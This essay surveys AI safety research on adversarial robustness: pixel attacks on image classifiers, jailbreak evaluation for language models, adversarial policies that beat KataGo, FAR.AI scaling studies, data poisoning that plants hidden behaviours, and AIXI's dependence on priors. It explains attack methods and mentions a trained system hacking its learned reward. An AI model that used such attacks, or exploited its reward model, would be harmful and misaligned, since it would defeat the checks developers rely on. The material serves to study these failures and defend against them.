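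Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. CIFAR-10, a standard test, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The numbers run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. By lowering every number with a positive weight and raising every number with a negative one, the attacker reduces the total by

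$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.02. That is too little to change the classifier's answer for a cat image with a total of 0.5, but an attacker can still change it.

Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can find the right changes in much the same way. Developers train a network by computing a gradient, which shows how to adjust each of its internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker computes the gradient for the pixels instead and adjusts them to increase the errors. Carlini found this surprising as a security researcher, because nobody can find bugs in ordinary software by following a gradient.

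The limit of 8/255 made the problem measurable. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give the general definition. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, the worst an attacker can do is

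$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of images within the limit and $d$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they are the same. If $\delta^*(x)$ is 0, no permitted change alters the label.

Checking every permitted image is usually impossible. A successful attack proves that $\delta^*(x)$ is 1, and a mathematical certificate can sometimes prove that it is 0. A failed attack proves neither, because the classifier may be robust or the attack may have been weak. Researchers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly, so a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is.

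### Why this counted as safety research

Carlini argued that some classifiers, such as those that detect intruders or malicious software, do face attackers, though he agreed that nobody is going to attack a classifier to make it mistake a cat for guacamole. He also argued that attacks give a good estimate of the worst case. If someone who is trying to make a system fail cannot do it, the system is unlikely to fail that way by chance.

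Hendrycks gave a reason closer to the concerns of Turner and Skalse. In a chapter he wrote with Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, he treated hacking a learned reward as a kind of adversarial attack in which the system being trained is the attacker. Making the learned reward robust would therefore help even if no human tried to fool it.

### Nine thousand papers

Carlini told the alignment researchers that his own field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. His example was a defence that had appeared at a leading computer security conference earlier that year. Its classifier was 92 percent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the defenders' own attack on a sample of the images, the accuracy rose to 100 percent, although an attack should lower it. He reasoned that moving the pixels in the opposite direction should make the classifier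 worse. Changing one character of code reversed the direction, and the accuracy fell to 5 percent.

The pattern behind this anecdote is well documented. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences that Carlini co-wrote, noted that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from top machine learning conferences that later attacks defeated, often with methods that already existed when the defence came out.

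Some people told Carlini that he should judge the field by its best work, so he also showed the highest accuracy anyone had achieved on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks from 2020. Progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear, and from that trend he would have expected about 90 percent accuracy by the time of his talk. Instead, progress levelled off over the following four years. He allowed that the problem might have been too hard, since the attacker has full access to the network and can change any pixel, though a five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole.

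Hendrycks and his co-authors described adversarial training as the only defence widely regarded as having stood the test of time. In this method, developers attack their own network at every step of training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. This takes at least ten times as much training.

### What Hendrycks worked on

The table sorts the ten papers in the thesis by the kind of system they study.

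| Subject | Systems studied |
|---|---|
| Pre-training for robustness and better estimates of uncertainty | Image classifiers |
| Self-supervised learning for the same purposes | Image classifiers |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs in realistic settings | Image classifiers |
| Robustness to changes in the kind of text | Language models |
| Natural photographs that fool classifiers | Image classifiers |
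| Comparison of many kinds of robustness | Image classifiers |
| PixMix, which mixes fractals and similar pictures into training images | Image classifiers |
| Predicting human moral judgements | Language models |
| Moral behaviour in text adventure games | RL agents guided by language models |
| Open problems in safety | Survey of the field |

The first paper improved on adversarial training. Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika adversarially trained a network on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, after shrinking its images to CIFAR size. They then gave it a short round of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, and tested it with 20-step attacks under the 8/255 limit.

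| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, ordinary images | CIFAR-100, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, after pre-training on ImageNet | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

This was a large gain by the standards of the field. Removing the ImageNet categories that overlapped with CIFAR-10 made little difference, so the gain did not come simply from the network having seen the same subjects before. But the network still mislabelled more than four in ten small images under attack, and it was less accurate on ordinary images than an undefended network.

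Much of the rest of the thesis concerns failures that nobody causes on purpose. Hendrycks had built a test, ImageNet-C, that applies 75 distortions to photographs, including noise, blur and simulated weather. He also worked on detecting inputs that belong to none of the categories a classifier was trained on. In 2016, he and Kevin Gimpel had proposed a simple method that flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. A classifier of cats and dogs might give a cat photograph a 98 percent probability of being a cat, but give a rhinoceros photograph only 60 percent for the more likely category. A cut-off at 80 percent would then flag the rhinoceros for a person to check.

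This method is weak because networks are often confident about images unlike those they were trained on. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich therefore trained a classifier to give every category the same probability when shown unrelated images. A classifier trained this way with images of rhinoceroses and telephones would also be less confident about emojis and aeroplanes. Pre-training also helped networks detect unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it raised the chance that an unfamiliar image received a higher anomaly score than a familiar one from 69.4 to 83.1 percent.

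The paper on text adventures was closest to the work in other AI safety theses. Hendrycks and his colleagues took 25 games, mostly from the 1980s, and had annotators mark morally significant events in over 400,000 lines of source code. The games were poor moral teachers. In expert playthroughs, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. The researchers used one language model to suggest actions and another to judge whether each was immoral. If $Q$ is the future reward an RL agent expects from an action, they changed it to

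$$Q' = Q - 10 \quad\text{if the judge considers the action immoral.}$$

An action worth 4 points then counts as −6, so the agent chooses a harmless one worth 1 instead. The average score for immoral behaviour fell from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of each game completed barely changed, from 3.68 to 3.64 percent. When the researchers replaced the judge with their own annotations, the score fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining bad behaviour came from the judge's mistakes. Results from an agent that completes less than 4 percent of a game are weak evidence of how a capable one would behave, but the design did not depend on the agent's reward being correct.

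In the final research chapter, Hendrycks and his co-authors urged researchers to look beyond small pixel changes and warned against concentrating too heavily on any one simplification. A malicious program can get past a detector without looking almost identical to a harmless one, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Four years later, Carlini co-wrote a paper about language models with a rather different emphasis.

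### Whether the lessons apply to language models

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones involving images. They first published the argument in February 2025, then gave it a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, for the 2026 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

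A successful attack is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. An image has a correct label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people disagree about whether particular answers are harmful. The limit on what an attacker may change also disappears. Researchers restricted changes to a picture of a cat so that it would still show a cat, whereas a developer wants a language model never to give certain kinds of help, whatever the input. Some attackers can even retrain a model that they have downloaded. Retraining would be a pointless way to attack an image classifier, since anyone can train one to be wrong, but it makes sense for an attacker who wants dangerous information that a language model still contains.

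Finding a solution is harder partly because text consists of separate words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot move slightly from one word towards another, so gradients are much less useful. Automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues cite 2024 evidence that people still found worse failures in language models than automated methods did. Weak automated attacks also hurt defenders, because adversarial training requires strong attacks. In practice, defenders train against attacks they already know about.

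Another language model then usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also get an excellent score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that such judges don't reliably measure adversarial robustness. Developers also update proprietary models without saying so, so an attack may stop working because of a real improvement or because of a new filter.

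After Carlini's talk, Adam Gleave, whose thesis was about attacks on game-playing agents, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because an image can have a million continuous values, while a text input may be a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possibilities. But he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

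Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis but put more weight on what researchers should do about it. They explain that researchers have already lost one useful check on their tests. Any image classifier must fail if the attacker can change the picture without limit, so when a defence withstood such an attack, researchers knew the test was faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without limits, so researchers learn nothing when a defence withstands one.

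They suggest studying narrower questions with clear answers. One is whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Another is whether an attack can extract a key from a model trained to reveal it only after a particular hidden input. Researchers would know in advance that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each method came to finding one. Schwinn and colleagues also want public leaderboards, more work on open models, and access to fixed versions of proprietary ones.

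Rando and colleagues make a similar recommendation for research that aims at scientific understanding, though they still see value in demonstrating attacks on real products. Hendrycks and Carlini described the drawback of simplification in 2021, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge it. Image defences that did well within the pixel limit could fail after a simple change of colour, and people have got past the safeguards of leading language models by rewording requests in ways that automated attacks had not found. Research using the pixel limit provided clear and useful evidence that defences failed, but it did not lead to a working one.

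### The case for progress

Even Carlini did not think the decade of work on images had been wasted. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he complained that researchers kept publishing defences that undergraduates could break, but he also said the field had become very good at testing defences when it tried. He was most surprised by certified robustness on ImageNet, where a proof guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Such proofs have not carried over well to language models. Schwinn and colleagues see major obstacles to certifying these models because of their size and the complexity of language.

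The best argument that defences for language models have progressed is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Defenders also have an advantage they lacked with images, because a harmful request or answer usually has a meaning that a filter could recognise, while a tiny change to a cat picture does not. Schwinn and colleagues describe strong results from classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs. The goal may be simpler too. An image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, but there are some instructions that a language model should never give to anyone.

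Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways, so even a standard of "never" is difficult to test. They accept that developers may have reduced the average risk, but say the worst case has barely improved and most models still produce harmful outputs under attack. They also worry that layers of secret filters make independent testing harder.

Their title seems too strong if progress includes making misuse slower and rarer, which matters to a company with many users, but it is easier to defend if progress means knowing that a determined attacker will fail. Hendrycks's argument about learned rewards depends on something close to the second kind of progress, because a system under training may try far more inputs than any human attacker would.

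Some methods and people carried over to language models. Developers use adversarial training on these models, though against known attacks and without a clear limit on what those attacks can change. Another version disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input text, and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a 2024 paper on it. Mazeika, who worked on the pre-training paper in Hendrycks's thesis, was later first author on HarmBench, a standard test of attacks and defences for language models.

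### MMLU

Hendrycks and six colleagues released an exam for language models in September 2020, three months after GPT-3. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes the exam's multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, from college mathematics to professional medicine.

People without special training, recruited online, got 34.5 percent right. The researchers estimated that experts would get 89.8 percent. They based this estimate on 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87 percent for American medical licensing, and made an educated guess where they had no such score.

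Other laboratories soon adopted MMLU. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (December 2021) reported that its new model, Gopher, scored 60 percent, compared with 43.9 percent for GPT-3 and 32.4 percent for GPT-2. Gopher's score was already above the 57.1 percent that forecasters had predicted for June 2022. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), from the French company Mistral, cites MMLU and MATH, a mathematics test that Hendrycks and mostly the same colleagues released in 2021. By then developers routinely reported scores on such tests when they announced a model, and language researchers were increasingly building benchmarks.

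The scores reached the expert estimate within about three years of the test's release. OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90 percent for Gemini Ultra that December. Once the leading models all scored around 90 percent, developers could no longer use the test to tell which was better, so they moved on to harder tests.

MMLU was probably the most widely used product of the seven doctorates, but the thesis cites it only in a sentence about teaching the law to AI systems, perhaps because it didn't fit the subject. In the table of results for adversarial pre-training, Hendrycks and his co-authors labelled accuracy on ordinary images "capabilities" and accuracy under attack "safety". By that division, MMLU measures a capability, because it tests what a model knows when nobody is trying to fool it.

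## Attacks on game-playing agents: Adam Gleave's thesis at Berkeley

Adam Gleave began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and finished it in late 2022. His best-known work there was a way of attacking AI agents that play games. He tried it on simulated robots and then, with collaborators, on a Go program stronger than any human player. Neither kind of agent is central to AI research now, but language models have the same problem. A system that is excellent on average may still fail badly against someone who looks for its weaknesses.

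In his thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), Gleave recalled spending most of his first year reading widely and discussing research agendas, while other students already had projects close to publication. He felt he was wasting his time, but later thought that year had prepared him for the rest of the doctorate. His adviser, Stuart Russell, gave him a lot of freedom.

### An opponent trained against one agent

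Attacks on image classifiers usually change individual pixels. Gleave thought this was an unrealistic way to attack a robot, because anyone who can rewrite its sensor readings has easier ways to break it. But a pedestrian or another robot can affect what the robot sees just by moving.

An adversarial policy controls an opponent of this kind. The attacker trains it to beat one fixed agent, called the victim, using only moves that the game allows. It often wins without playing well, by creating odd situations that the victim handles badly.

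Keeping the victim fixed also makes the mathematics easier. In a game with two learners, each has to adapt as the other changes. A victim that never changes is just part of the environment. If $T$ gives the next state after both players act, the attacker faces

$$T_{\text{attacker}}(s,a) = T(s,a,a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy and $a_v$ the action it happens to choose. This is an ordinary MDP, so any RL algorithm can search for a winning policy. The attacker needs to see how the victim acts, but not how its network works.

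In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that an OpenAI team had trained to play simple sports. The robots had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers started from scratch and got a reward only at the end of each game. They trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent as long, which took under a day on a desktop computer. Gleave had been sure the attack would not work, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying. The paper appeared in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

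In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, so strange behaviour alone did not have this effect.

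To find out why the runner fell, the researchers hid the opponent from it by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a constant value. They also retrained the runner against a mixture of ordinary and adversarial blockers.

| Runner | Games won by the ordinary blocker | Games won by the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Blindfolded | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both | 57% | About 10% |

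The blindfolded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost always beat the adversarial one, so the attack worked through what the runner saw. The off-switch game relied on the principle that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker, but seeing the adversarial blocker hurt this runner.

Retraining protected the runner only against the blocker it had trained with. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new blocker won at least as often as the first one had, though it had to change its approach and trip the runner by lying in its way.

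The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but the attacker beat the other two only 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and his colleagues had predicted this because such robots have fewer joints to arrange in confusing ways, though Gleave acknowledged that they are also harder to topple.

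### The half about reward functions

The first half of the thesis is about learned reward functions and overlaps with the Oxford work of Joar Skalse, whom Gleave had mentored. The main contribution of this half is the EPIC measure, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). The usual way to test a learned reward was to train a policy on it and see how well the policy did. This test is weak evidence that the reward is right, and a policy that does well in one environment may do badly in another. EPIC compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy.

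It first removes differences due to potential shaping. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen range of states and actions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. For Skalse's cleaning robot, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the correlation is about 0.87, so the distance is about 0.26.

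In experiments, EPIC correctly gave equivalent rewards a distance of zero, while two simpler measures did not. It also predicted how well policies trained on a learned reward would perform, even in environments not used to learn that reward. Gleave credited Jan Leike, who advised him during an internship at DeepMind, with encouraging him to continue after a series of disappointing results.

Other researchers have used both halves of the thesis, EPIC and adversarial policies. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to check rewards from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) builds EPIC into a training method, and Skalse and colleagues generalised it in STARC. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement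 Learning* (2025) extends adversarial policies to settings with several parties, and cites other attacks and a proposed defence with a proof. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method that searches for situations where an agent fails, without training an opponent.

Adversarial policies seem to have had the wider audience. In his thesis, Gleave called them "by far my best-known work". He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2020 that some of his other papers had made equally important contributions but got nowhere near as much attention, because it was harder to make a compelling video about them.

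### Beating KataGo

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, which may be the only reason they lost to silly tricks. Gleave told Filan that it was still an open question whether the attack would work on something like AlphaGo. He expected it to be much harder because a Go program looks ahead before it moves, so an attacker would have to fool it even after it had seen some of the consequences.

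*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. An early version of the paper was in Gleave's thesis, and the final version appeared at ICML in 2023. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary on games against KataGo, starting with older and weaker versions. When the adversary planned its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

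The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely. The researchers added that rule to KataGo and attacked again.

The second adversary exploited a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of its own groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

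With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo did better with more search, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

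The adversary played Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor of the paper, studied its games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the research. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks on several of the best Go programs.

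KataGo was far better than any human on average, and it still made mistakes that an amateur could see. This ruled out a general lack of skill, the simplest explanation for the robots' failures. A program's average performance depends on which opponents it usually meets. If one opponent in a thousand knows a winning trick, the program's record will look almost perfect, but an attacker can use that trick in every game.

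The test is harsh because the attacker can practise endlessly against a victim that never learns. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the victim, since someone who could keep playing him at chess and wipe his memory after each game would probably find a way to make him do something incredibly stupid. This makes the comparison with human players less fair, but the situation is similar for a released AI model, because anyone can try many attacks on the same fixed network.

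### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. KataGo soon became nearly immune to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against a KataGo network from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer networks with more of this training and tried two further defences. First, they alternated between training adversaries and training KataGo against them for nine rounds. Second, they trained a Go program based on a transformer, because KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. They estimated that the new program played at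 the level of top humans. The table shows how newly trained ring attacks did against each defence.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, up to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
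| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs searched to different depths. But every defence failed against a new attacker. One adversary found an unrelated trick, making KataGo give away two stones needlessly, and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at a lower search setting.

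The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat nearly all the adversaries it had already played, and one new attacker that won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps won only 4 percent at 4,096. Gleave's thesis reported that in simpler games, training an agent against a varied population of opponents also made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The researchers therefore suggested looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks, and did not rule out that a Go program could become fully robust. The newest network they tested was from May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

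### FAR.AI's argument about advanced systems

In 2020 Gleave expected the problem to outlast the methods he used to study it. He told Filan he hoped researchers would remember that agents can fail in surprising ways, even if nobody used the same RL algorithms in ten years. He did not think the problem was specific to neural networks. Any powerful learner will encounter only some of the possible situations in training, and an opponent can look for the others.

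Gleave's research is connected to language models through FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation he co-founded in 2022. Its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that advanced systems will probably remain exploitable and that this undermines many plans for making them safe. Most of those plans use one AI system to help train or check another. In RLHF, for example, training pushes the main model to exploit any weakness in the reward model. Dan Hendrycks had the same concern.

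The essay gives a 20 percent chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45 percent chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35 percent chance that they never will. It counts the problem as solved if attackers cannot in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they could still cause smaller failures. These estimates are subjective and rest mainly on the poor record of defences so far.

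If the essay is right, developers need safety methods that work even when some of their AI systems have weaknesses. One suggestion is to periodically return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest overseer. The overseer could then make a mistake, as long as it did not keep repeating it.

Go may be a poor guide to language models. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that this caused its blind spot. Language models learn from a huge variety of human text. KataGo's network is also tiny by comparison, so its weakness might disappear in a large enough system.

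FAR.AI replied that robustness should have been unusually easy to achieve in Go, because the aim of the game is to withstand an opponent, the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and KataGo checks candidate moves by searching ahead. If such a system still fails, expecting robustness from one with a less clearly defined task would be optimistic. In the essay, FAR.AI also pointed out that language models were already exploitable, even after training against attacks.

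One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that skill automatically brings robustness, so the reply is convincing on that point. It is weaker as a prediction, because a blind spot caused by self-play may not have an equivalent in a model trained on text. Researchers can also test the objection about size directly on language models. The essay called for such tests, particularly of whether robustness improves as fast as other abilities when models grow.

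### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which Gleave co-authored, was FAR.AI's main study of this question. It used two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the tasks had only two possible answers, such as whether an email was spam. This avoided having to decide what counts as a harmful answer, but it also made the setup less like a real chatbot. The attacks added a short string of text to the end of the input, and the strongest attack used gradients to choose that text.

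Without special training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

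Training on attacked examples worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from over 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness, but more computing. They were also more robust when the researchers moved the attacking text a little way back from the end of the input. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacking text came at the very beginning.

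Howe and colleagues then examined whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more compute. For a given model, they measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time as the defender trains for longer. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than double to keep up, so the attacker gained. If the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

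Attackers therefore had the advantage at every size tested. But their advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more resources than defending it. This is the most hopeful result in FAR.AI's work on the subject, and also the least certain, because it extrapolates well beyond the models in the study. It also depends on the defender knowing roughly what kind of attack to expect.

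Size may be a disadvantage when an attacker can tamper with the training data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, another study with FAR.AI authors, and found that larger ones were significantly more susceptible. Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In that experiment larger models were as easy to corrupt as smaller ones, even though developers usually train them on far more text, of which 250 documents are a smaller share.

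The newest comparisons do not settle whether larger models are more robust. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found no statistically significant link between size and robustness, but it covered only seven models, so only a very strong link would have been significant. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Claude models, and the newest, Fable 5.1, was the least robust to the attacks used on all three. Developers change much more than size between releases, so this is not a test of scale, but it is evidence against assuming that each new model will be harder to attack than the last.

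## Theory of ideal agents: Jan Leike and Tom Everitt at the Australian National University

Jan Leike and Tom Everitt both wrote their theses under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University, Leike in 2016 and Everitt in 2018. Both began from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Leike, who encouraged Gleave's work at DeepMind, left this kind of theory for experiments soon after his thesis, years before the field turned to language models. Everitt moved on to diagrams of cause and effect, and later to testing language models.

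Leike became interested in advanced AI in about 2012, when it was unclear how anyone might build it. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said he had chosen theory for this reason, because he wanted to work on something general and more timeless.

### An agent with unlimited computing power

AIXI is an RL agent that knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program could produce it. It considers every such program. Each one is a hypothesis $\nu$ about which observations and rewards will follow the agent's actions. AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

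$$\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward that $\pi$ would earn if $\nu$ were true, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. These starting weights are the agent's prior. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them. Nobody could build it, because it would have to run infinitely many programs at once.

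AIXI does not need the usual MDP assumptions that an agent can observe everything relevant and recover from its mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that an agent playing an Atari game sees nearly everything relevant on the screen and can start again when it loses. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot start again and learn from its mistake.

A small version has two buttons and two hypotheses. Under both hypotheses, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Under the first, the right button gives a reward of 1 each time. Under the second, the right button is a trap, and pressing it once means a reward of 0 forever.

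Suppose the shortest programs for these hypotheses are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Pressing right is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, and pressing left forever is worth 0.5. The agent presses right and learns from the reward which hypothesis is true. Pressing left first would not have helped, because the left button gives the same reward under both hypotheses.

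### What a bad prior does

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that in another language the trap takes 3 bits and "right pays" takes 5. Pressing right is now worth only 0.2, so the agent presses left forever. If the right button really gives a reward of 1, the agent gets half of what it could have and never finds out, because both hypotheses predict what it sees equally well.

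Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the full AIXI has the same problem. For any policy a computer could follow, they added a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally until the agent departs from that policy, after which it gets no reward forever. They gave this hypothesis far more weight than all the ordinary ones combined. If the ratio is 1 to 0.1, the added hypothesis has a weight of about 0.91 and the rest about 0.09. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.09, even if it would lead to perfect rewards. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing so, and experience never changes the ratio.

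They called this a dogmatic prior. An agent with such a prior still fits the definition of AIXI, because the prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight. In one of their examples, an agent has to predict a sequence of bits, and its prior makes it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

The choice of language matters much less for pure prediction, where changing it adds only a limited number of errors. Unlike an agent, which sees only the results of the actions it takes, a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

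The result undermined existing claims that AIXI was optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, because for any rival policy there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the rival from the moment they differ. Hutter and Shane Legg had also proposed the sum that AIXI maximises as a measure of intelligence. But an AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum under another, and under some languages a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining claim to optimality that was both objective and non-trivial.

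These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter said people should regard the languages behind them as unnatural. A defender of AIXI could reply that nobody would pick such a language, but would then have to say what makes a language natural without already having a preferred one. Leike and Hutter knew of no successful attempt to do this.

Leike's thesis offered a partial remedy, Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike proved that the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best available, whatever the prior. With the second language, the two-button agent would pick "right pays" about one time in five, so it would soon try the right button.

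But if the button is a trap, the agent then gets nothing forever. It still counts as optimal in the long run because no policy can do better from inside the trap. Leike and Hutter had noticed this weakness in a similar criterion. A stronger guarantee in the thesis, that average losses shrink towards zero, requires assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This is a strong assumption in safety research, where researchers worry about mistakes that nobody can undo.

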